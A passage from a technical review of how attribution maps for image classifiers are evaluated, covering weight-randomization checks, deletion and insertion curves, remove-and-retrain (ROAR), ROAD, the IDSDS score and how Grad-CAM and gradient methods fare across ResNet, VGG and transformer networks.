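| Smooth | 0.688 | 0.678 |
| Efficient | 0.630 | 0.646 |

For this group, the smooth version was slightly more reliable than the original, and the efficient version was slightly less reliable. The efficient version did better with other groups of methods, but no version scored close to 1 in any setting.

### How recent papers use the test

The free software library Quantus includes these versions, and researchers now often report them as one score among several. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, applies the efficient version to satellite and aerial images. It also compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class, a check that needs no randomization.

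Grad-CAM's scores on these tests are hard to interpret. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) ran the original, smooth and efficient versions on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T at different stages of training. Grad-CAM scored zero or nearly zero on all three versions, and the paper concludes that these measures are unsuited to it. The paper treats low values as good in all three, but zero does not always mean the same thing. In the original and smooth versions, it means that the map after randomization has nothing in common with the map before, which is the best possible result, while in the efficient version it means that the map's entropy did not change, which is a poor result by Hedström and colleagues' definition. A Grad-CAM map can score zero in both senses if its highlighted regions move but keep their size and brightness.

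*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters for smooth maps. It randomized all the weights of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and compared the maps before and after for 28 images. One of its measures was cosine similarity, which multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds up the results and divides by the product of the maps' magnitudes. It is misleading when all the scores are positive and similar. For example, maps with scores of 10, 11, 12 and 12, 11, 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the pixels in opposite order.

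| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| RISE (hides random parts of the image) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Grad-CAM and RISE would fail badly if judged by cosine similarity, but their rank correlations are close to zero, and RISE's most important patches overlap no more than chance would predict (about 0.10). *qZACH-ViT* warns against reading the cosine values alone, but then describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures. Grad-CAM and RISE actually have lower rank correlations and overlap than Integrated Gradients. These results come from a vision transformer, but the warning about cosine similarity also applies to convolutional networks, because Grad-CAM maps are smooth in both.

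Randomizing a fixed number of layers can make scores hard to compare between networks of different sizes. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten random layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Ten layers are most of a small network but a small part of a 150-layer one. Because the score uses the absolute value, it also treats a map whose signs have all flipped as unchanged. The test used 32 images and a single random draw.

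*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps instead of the maps. It describes the backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between the path weights of two networks. Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained from randomized networks even where their maps looked alike. The network's weights can therefore affect the backward pass in ways that disappear when the paths are summed into one score per pixel. The comparison helps locate where a method loses information, but a user who sees only the map still can't tell the two networks apart.

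*GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on a weather model built as a graph network, using five random sets of weights instead of one. It compared the trained network's map with the maps from the random networks, and also compared each map with the input data. The comparison with the input is a useful control for image classifiers too. If a photograph correlates about equally well with the trained and random networks' maps, the similarity between the maps probably comes from the photograph, which is the effect Sundararajan and Taly found in MNIST digits.

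## Tests that remove the pixels ranked most important

An attribution map can change completely when the network's weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. Removal tests check the map's ranking by removing the highest-scoring pixels, which should lower the network's output if those pixels mattered. Because these tests define importance as the effect of removal, a map that correctly measures something else, such as local sensitivity, can score poorly.

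### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the usual form of these tests because they wanted to measure faithfulness without relying on human opinion.

In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by attribution score, replaces the top few with a constant value, and records the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. It then replaces the next few and continues until the whole image is blank. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A small area is good because it means that the probability fell early. If the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time, two maps of the same image might give these results:

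| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, good ranking | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Probability, poor ranking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |

The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image because a network can classify an oval of restored pixels on a plain background as a balloon. They didn't use blurring for deletion because a good network can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

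The deletion area is easy to compute but harder to interpret. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, ranked the pixels of an albatross photograph with Integrated Gradients and got a deletion area of 0.27. They took this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network can no longer recognize the albatross at all. That reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0, and a curve that declines gradually can have the same area. The test also uses only the order of the scores, so scoring three pixels 100, 2 and 1 gives the same result as scoring them 3, 2 and 1. Hama and colleagues showed that ranking features by their Shapley values does not always give the best area when the features interact, so a map of exact Shapley values can score worse than another map on this test.

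Deletion favors maps that pick out a few small regions sharply, while insertion favors maps that are more spread out, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The paper prefers deletion because its altered images start close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Unfamiliar images

Both tests have the same weakness. A photograph with grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the probability may fall because evidence is missing or simply because the image is unusual.

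In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, the accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

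In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, citing earlier experiments in which a random ranking did about as well as real attribution methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first. This tests whether low-scoring pixels are unimportant, but it doesn't establish that the highest-scoring pixels matter most.

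### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution, called ROAR (remove and retrain). They trained a ResNet-50 and computed an attribution map for every training and test image. They then replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, because the removed pixels contained information the new network needed.

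They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the 12 useless features as more important than the other four. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining, which made this bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

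The main experiment used three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 estimators of importance, based on plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. For each of these three, they also tested a squared version and three ways of combining maps from 15 noisy copies of the image: SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which takes the variance of each pixel's scores instead of the mean. Two controls did not use the network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. The team produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Half of the datasets were for a reverse test that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, but this test found little difference between the methods.

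The table gives the accuracy in percent after retraining with the 90% of pixels ranked most important removed. The SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad rows use plain gradients as the underlying method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
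| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Hooker and colleagues report that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. In their detailed results, however, with 10% of the pixels removed, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. When SmoothGrad maps based on plain gradients were used to remove 90% of the pixels, accuracy on Birdsnap was still 65.02%, almost as high as on clean images.

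SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random with all three underlying methods. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain this, but noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

The ROAR researchers did not test Grad-CAM. They chose methods that had available code and clear instructions and were easy to apply to a ResNet-50, and said the size of the experiment kept them from testing more. ROAR's best-known result is therefore not evidence for or against Grad-CAM.

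### Redundant pixels and a different network

The most basic objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map describes. The retrained network's accuracy depends on how much information about the label is left in the images, whether or not the original network used the missing part. Suppose a network recognizes a bird by its beak and a map correctly ranks the beak first. A new network trained on images without beaks may learn to use the wings and be just as accurate, in which case the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the original network may still have used the missing pixels.

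Redundancy also hides importance without retraining. Let $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs at 1:

| Inputs set to zero | None | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either input alone has no effect, although the output depends entirely on the two together. A deletion curve would stay flat until both were removed.

If the test retrains the network after removing pixels, a correct ranking can score worse than a random one. Suppose each image has four pixels, A to D. A and D each reveal which of two classes the image belongs to, B and C reveal nothing, and the original network uses only A. A correct map ranks A first. The other three pixels have no influence on the network, so any order is correct for them, including B, C, D. Removing the top half of that ranking deletes A and B, and the retrained network can still classify every image correctly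 using D. Random removal deletes both A and D in one image out of six, and the retrained network has to guess on those images. Its accuracy therefore drops to about 92%, and because a larger drop counts as a better score, the random ranking beats the correct one.

Hooker and colleagues described a similar problem for decision stumps, simple models that ignore most of their inputs. They considered ROAR valid for deep networks because these allow every input to contribute. But a deep network can also learn to ignore a redundant feature, so this argument is not conclusive. Photographs are redundant enough that a random 10% of the pixels still gave 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet.

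### The shape of the holes

Another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, is that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right side of an image. A good map ranks the object's pixels first, so they are removed first. A retrained network can then get every answer right by checking which side has missing pixels, and the map gets the worst possible score under ROAR.

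They expressed this as an equation. Let $x'$ be the altered image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, which records which pixels are missing. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information available to the retrained network, which limits its accuracy. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information that the mask adds to the altered image. If the holes all have the same colour, the altered image shows exactly where they are, so the third term is close to zero and doesn't offset the second.

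To measure this leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) from the masks alone, without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images.

Their solution is to make the holes hard to see. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours and add a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the half of the pixels ranked most important, again for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. Accuracy on clean images was 84.5%.

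| Replacement for missing pixels | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 14.67% | 74.95% |
| Noisy average of neighbours | 45.63% | 67.52% |

Both rows use the same ranking, so the same kind of information is missing, but the results are very different. With the less conspicuous filling, the original network does better because the images look less strange, while the retrained network does worse, probably because it can no longer infer the class from the holes.

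With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for holes of a constant colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias), which took 33 seconds per method instead of more than an hour. The order of removal also mattered less. The correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first was 0.61 with the new filling, compared with −0.01 for constant holes with retraining.

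These numbers come from tests of eight methods on CIFAR-10. The eight did not include Grad-CAM or a random ranking. A repeat with ResNet-50 on Food-101 gave less clear results. Results with and without retraining still agreed closely, but without retraining, the two orders of removal agreed slightly less than they had when removed pixels were filled with a constant value.

### Blurring improves the score

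A third objection concerns how the removed pixels are arranged. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two rankings that ignore the network. One removes random scattered pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained a ResNet-50 on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and measured its accuracy:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
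|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

A network can use neighbouring pixels to fill in scattered missing ones, but it can't reconstruct a bird hidden behind a large rectangle. A map that ranks the rectangle's pixels as most important would therefore score very well on ROAR, even though it contains no information about the network.

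This suggests an easy way to improve a score. Blurring a map merges its scattered bright points into connected areas. It can't add information about the network, because the blurring uses only the map. Song and colleagues stated this as an inequality:

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde A$ the processed map, and $Z$ the network and the attribution method. Processing a map therefore cannot add information about $Z$, but it can still improve the ROAR score. Suppose the label always equals the first of two pixels, and the map ranks the first pixel higher for one network and the second pixel higher for another. The map then contains information about which network produced it. If a program replaces both maps with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, that information is lost. But ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines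 the label, so the score improves.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using nine kinds of map and removing 10, 30 or 50% of the pixels. Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum to its surroundings did so in 74. ROAD did not solve the problem, since the same two filters improved its scores in 78 and 76 comparisons. These counts record only the direction of each change, and some changes were small. Results for squared Grad-CAM maps were inconclusive, possibly because Grad-CAM maps are already smooth and more blurring changes them little.

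### How much of "worse than random" holds up

Hooker and colleagues' measurements are solid, with three large datasets, five training runs for each result and little variation between runs. It is much less certain that gradient-based maps are worse than random guesses at identifying what the original network used.

Part of the result depends on how the ranking treats negative scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked the basic maps with their signs. If four pixels have gradients of 5, −4, 1 and 0, a signed ranking removes the pixel with −4 last, although it has the second-largest influence. When 90% of the pixels have been removed, the remaining 10% are those with the lowest scores, which may include some of the most influential pixels. Squaring the scores fixes this, and the squared versions of all three basic methods did only slightly better than random. Simonyan and colleagues originally defined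 the plain gradient map with absolute values, which give the same ranking as squares, so the worse-than-random result does not apply to their version.

Leakage, where the shape of the mask reveals the class, probably also explains part of why real maps can look worse than random. A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage cannot affect the random ranking. In Hooker and colleagues' own results for guided backpropagation on Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 55.47% to 59.76% when the share of removed pixels increased from 50% to 90%. This is difficult to explain without leakage, because the remaining pixels can't have gained information, but a mask that traces the edges of a bird may have become easier for the network to recognize.

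Rong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad ranked last when the removed pixels were replaced with a constant value and first when they were filled in using Rong and colleagues' method. However, even with the constant value, ordinary Integrated Gradients ranked ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, unlike in Hooker and colleagues' results, so findings on such small images may not carry over to ImageNet.

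The results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also look less impressive next to the random rectangle. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that their maps ranked highest reduced accuracy to between 5% and 16%. A random rectangle reduced it to 5.3% on CUB-200, though the comparison is only approximate because CUB-200 is a different set of bird photographs. The two methods may find what the network uses, but removing large connected areas could cause much of the drop in accuracy.

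ROAR gives little or no support to the claim that gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation correctly rank individual pixels in a ResNet-50. In most cases these methods did no better than an edge filter. This is a reason to doubt the fine details in their maps, but it does not prove that the highlighted pixels had no influence on the network.

### Grad-CAM's good scores

Khakzar and colleagues did include Grad-CAM in ROAR experiments, using CIFAR-10 with a small eight-layer ResNet and Birdsnap with a ResNet-50 and images 224 pixels wide. They trained three networks for each method and level of removal. Grad-CAM did well in both experiments, with accuracy falling much further than it did with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation.

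Khakzar and colleagues attributed this to smoothness. Their own two methods switch off the neurons with little influence on the prediction and then compute gradients. One traces the gradients back to the pixels and produces a grainy map. The other stops at an intermediate layer and enlarges the result, as Grad-CAM does. Only the second did better than Grad-CAM. Removing the pixels ranked highest in the grainy map left parts of each feature visible between them, and Khakzar and colleagues suspected that the retrained network could still use those parts.

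Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. With Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. It dropped much earlier with Grad-CAM, which did slightly better than their own method. They suspected that this advantage came from smoothness, and the gap disappeared when they smoothed their own maps.

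Grad-CAM also scored well in tests that don't retrain the network. Zhang and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. Grad-CAM was among the methods that located important regions, while Integrated Gradients did poorly on both tests. A good average score on ordinary photographs doesn't rule out the errors that averaging gradients can cause in VGG-16, because most of the highlighted region can cover the object even if its edge is in the wrong place.

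These experiments are evidence that Grad-CAM usually finds regions with information about the class. They don't show how much of its lead over pixel-level methods comes from better attribution and how much from removing connected areas. Scattered random pixels are too easy a comparison for Grad-CAM, so a fairer control would be a grid of random numbers with as many cells as the Grad-CAM map, enlarged in the same way. Another useful control would be a blob in the centre of every image, since many photographs have one object near the middle.

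### Breast MRI scans and the choice of replacement

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared Grad-CAM with a random ranking under several kinds of removal. They trained a vision transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each patch of an image influences the others, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested seven attribution methods on 116 scans. Most were designed for transformers, but the researchers also adapted Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

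The tests removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with an extreme black, an extreme white, or the lowest brightness in the scan. The extreme black and white were both outside the range of real scans. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's computations, so it needed no replacement. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention with gradients across all layers.

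| Ranking | Extreme black | Extreme white | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the two best methods with every replacement, but their order varied. Rollout was ahead by 0.001 with extreme black, Grad-CAM was ahead with white and with the lowest brightness, and they tied under attention masking. Differences this small are well within the margin of error.

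The random baselines matter more, because without them a reader might take Grad-CAM's score of 0.347 with extreme black patches for almost as good a result as its 0.336 with attention masking. With the black patches, random removal scored 0.355, so even the best methods were barely distinguishable from chance, apparently because the patches disrupted the network wherever they were. With attention masking, random removal scored 0.512, well above Grad-CAM's score.

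Insertion gave a similar result under attention masking, with areas of 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for Rollout and 0.505 for random. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, and slightly worse than random with extreme black. HiResCAM's proof covers neither transformers nor the effect of removing a patch, so these results don't contradict it.

One comparison suggests that smoothness doesn't fully explain Grad-CAM's success here. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, so the maps no longer referred to a particular prediction. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random baseline's 0.512. The averaged map has the same coarse grid, so it should have done well too if the grid alone were enough. However, the averaged version also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information was not the only change.

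The study covers a single task and a network that was right for only 57% of the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful map should describe even a poor network correctly, but they acknowledge that the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate network. The results also can't be transferred directly to a ResNet or DenseNet, because convolutional networks have no attention to mask and the removed pixels must be replaced with other values. One alternative is to train the network to handle missing patches from the start, as the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) does in comparisons of networks of different sizes.

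## Whether attribution gets worse in deeper and wider networks

Most of the common attribution methods were developed when VGG-16 was a large network. There is a mathematical reason to expect maps traced back to the pixels to become less reliable as networks get deeper. Only experiments can show whether this happens in trained networks and whether it also affects Grad-CAM.

### Shattered gradients

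A gradient describes the network's behaviour at one exact image, so it explains little if a slightly different image has a completely different gradient. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that depth can cause this in networks with random weights. They first computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced input values in toy networks with a single input and 200 neurons per layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one value to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The gradient of a 50-layer network with skip connections, like those in a ResNet, was somewhere in between.

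The explanation involves counting paths. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths to the output, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each of two inputs activates half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. At each layer, only half of the first input's active paths then remain active for the second, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$. Skip connections slow this loss because they are always open, and batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard range, slows it further:

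| Layers | Plain network: $1/2^L$ | Skip connections: $(3/4)^L$ | Skip connections and batch normalization: about $1/\sqrt{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 50 | $10^{-15}$ | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.14 |
| 100 | $10^{-30}$ | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.1 |

The last column applies to ResNets. Each skip connection spans a block of layers, and ResNet-18 has 8 blocks while ResNet-152 has 50. If $L$ counts blocks, the correlation falls gradually from about 0.35 in ResNet-18 to 0.14 in ResNet-152. Scaling down each block's output also helps. With a factor of 0.1, the correlation at 100 layers is still 0.7.

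These rates apply to untrained, fully connected networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the problem. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images, but did not test attribution maps. Two nearly identical images also share more active neurons than the proof assumes, so the rates probably overstate the problem for very small changes to an image.

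For an attribution map, $L$ is the number of layers between the output and the place where the gradient is taken. A plain gradient map uses a gradient propagated back through the whole network. Grad-CAM at the last layer of a ResNet uses a gradient propagated back through only one linear layer. That gradient is the same for every image, so it cannot shatter however deep the network is. If shattering were the main problem, plain gradient maps should get worse with depth and Grad-CAM should not.

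### A score that can compare networks

Deletion curves are unsuitable for comparing networks because they depend on how confident each network is, whatever its maps look like. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, therefore proposed the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), which uses only rankings. A program divides each image into 16 square patches and adds up the attribution scores in each one. It then deletes one patch at a time, by setting its pixels to zero, and records how far the logit of the correct class falls. The score is the rank correlation $r$ between the two lists, averaged over $N$ images:

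$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle a_{n,m}\big\rangle_m,\ \big\langle S(x_n) - S(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

Here $a_{n,m}$ is the sum of the attribution scores in patch $m$ of image $x_n$, $S$ is the logit, and $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch. Suppose an image has only four patches and a logit of 10:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of attribution scores | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
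| Logit without the patch | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Drop in the logit | 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Rank by attribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank by drop | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The map has B and C in the wrong order. With four patches, the rank correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank, which is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$. A map that put B first, C second and A third would score only 0.2. Doubling all the network's logits would double the drops but leave the ranks unchanged, so a network doesn't score higher just for being more confident.

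Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned each network for 30 passes through the training images, with one random patch missing from half of them, so that the network would be familiar with images that have holes. Because the position of the hole is random, the network can't infer the class from it. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test all attribution methods, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each method.

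Fine-tuning changed the networks only a little. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on complete images, and from 41.94% to 53.97% when the most damaging patch was deleted from each image. The original and fine-tuned versions differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they assigned to the correct class, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

IDSDS can't judge details within a patch. It also deletes only one patch at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence.

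### How the methods score on a ResNet-50

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 methods, including two designed for vision transformers and two networks built to be explainable. They did not evaluate guided backpropagation. The table compares selected methods' scores on ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Original network | Fine-tuned network (IDSDS) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of random pixel values | 0.261 | 0.255 |
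| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.319 | 0.213 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradients | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Gradient times input | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.090 | 0.049 |

Grad-CAM had the highest score on the original network, but fell behind one version of Integrated Gradients after the network had been adapted to missing patches. Part of Grad-CAM's success in ordinary removal tests may therefore come from how the network responds to unfamiliar images. XGrad-CAM scored the same as Grad-CAM, as expected in a network with global average pooling.

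Even the best score, 0.255, is low. In the four-patch example, a map with a similar score swapped the most important patch with the third most important. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so their ranking of fine details was close to random. The order of the methods was still stable, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between 16 and 64 patches, and at least 0.96 when noise or blur replaced the zeros.

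Taking absolute values, which discards the signs of the attributions, cut the score of the best version of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125, whereas earlier studies had found that absolute values do better in deletion tests. Hesse and colleagues suspected that signs matter most for small changes to an image, such as one missing patch, and that magnitudes matter most when most of the image is gone.

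### Depth, width and architecture

Attribution scores fell steadily from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, and VGG networks also scored lower with more layers. Most methods did worse on a wide ResNet-50, which has more filters per layer, than on the standard version. Hesse and colleagues printed exact scores only for the standard ResNet-50 and the two explainable networks. For the others they published plots and described the direction of change, so the table gives numbers for accuracy but mostly shows only whether attribution scores rose or fell.

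| Network (fine-tuned) | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging patch | IDSDS compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.55% | 43.42% | Higher |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92% | 53.97% | Best method: 0.255 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.90% | 55.90% | Lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.78% | 57.52% | Lowest of the four depths |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.47% | 57.68% | Lower for most methods |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization | 75.14% | 49.34% | Higher |
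| ResNet-50 without batch normalization or biases | 73.28% | 48.05% | Higher still for most methods |
| VGG-16 | 72.07% | 46.31% | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 82.74% | 64.55% | Lower |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.81% | 38.26% | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | 68.37% | 55.21% | 0.797 |

Depth seems to matter more than the number of weights, which does not explain these results. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, more than five times as many as ResNet-50, but attribution methods did better on it. ResNet-152 and the wide ResNet-50 have similar accuracy and size, with about 60 and 69 million weights. Yet in Hesse and colleagues' comparison, IDSDS fell more when accuracy was gained through depth than when it was gained through width.

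Shattered gradients are not a convincing explanation either. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so its gradients should shatter much faster than a ResNet-50's. Batch normalization slows shattering, but scores improved when Hesse and colleagues removed it. (The version without it starts training from specially chosen weights, so the formulas don't apply exactly.)

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM tended to be the best methods on high-scoring networks, while Integrated Gradients tended to be best on low-scoring ones. Grad-CAM therefore seems to lose more than Integrated Gradients on low-scoring networks, although its gradients at the last layer of a ResNet cannot shatter. Hesse and colleagues suggested that the last layer is enough for simple networks, but that other networks require a method that uses all layers. This fits Zhang and Günther's observation that cells in deeper face recognition networks depended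 on pixels far from their own position.

The decline may also come partly from the test. Removing the most damaging patch lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points in ResNet-18 but only 21 in ResNet-152, so deeper networks apparently depend less on any single patch. If several patches can replace one another, removing each one causes a smaller and more similar drop in the logit, and the order of the drops is harder to predict even with a good map. But BagNet-33 lost only 13 points and still had by far the highest IDSDS, so robustness alone doesn't lead to a low score.

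### Biases, softmax and explainable networks

A network's biases affect its output but don't belong to any pixel, so they are a likely source of error in attribution maps. Removing batch normalization, which includes bias terms, improved the score of every method tested on ResNet-50. Removing the remaining biases improved almost all the scores further. Together, the two steps lowered the network's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. VGG-16 showed a similar pattern. Its original design has no batch normalization, which may explain some of its advantage over ResNet-50.

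Almost every method scored lower on IDSDS when Hesse and colleagues computed the maps from softmax probabilities instead of logits. This is partly because IDSDS measures importance by the drop in the logit, which is as ambiguous as the logit's gradient. The result therefore doesn't show whether logits or probabilities better explain why a network chose one class over another.

BagNet-33 has a similar number of layers to ResNet-50, but many of them have smaller filters, so each cell of its last feature maps depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. Deleting a patch therefore changes only the cells whose squares overlap it, and the network averages the evidence from all the cells. Single deletions suit a network that adds up local evidence in this way, which makes its score of 0.797 much less surprising. The score also shows that a deep network can have accurate maps if each cell depends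 on a small part of the image. B-cos ResNet-50, whose layers are designed to make its output easier to trace to the input, scored 0.314 with little loss of classification accuracy.

Across all the networks, the more accurate ones tended to have lower best scores. Hesse and colleagues interpreted this as evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The comparison can't establish that accuracy itself causes the decline, since the networks also differ in depth, width and design. It also includes only one pretrained network of each kind. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 again with different random seeds barely changed the results, but every run started from the same pretrained weights.

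### Two studies with different answers

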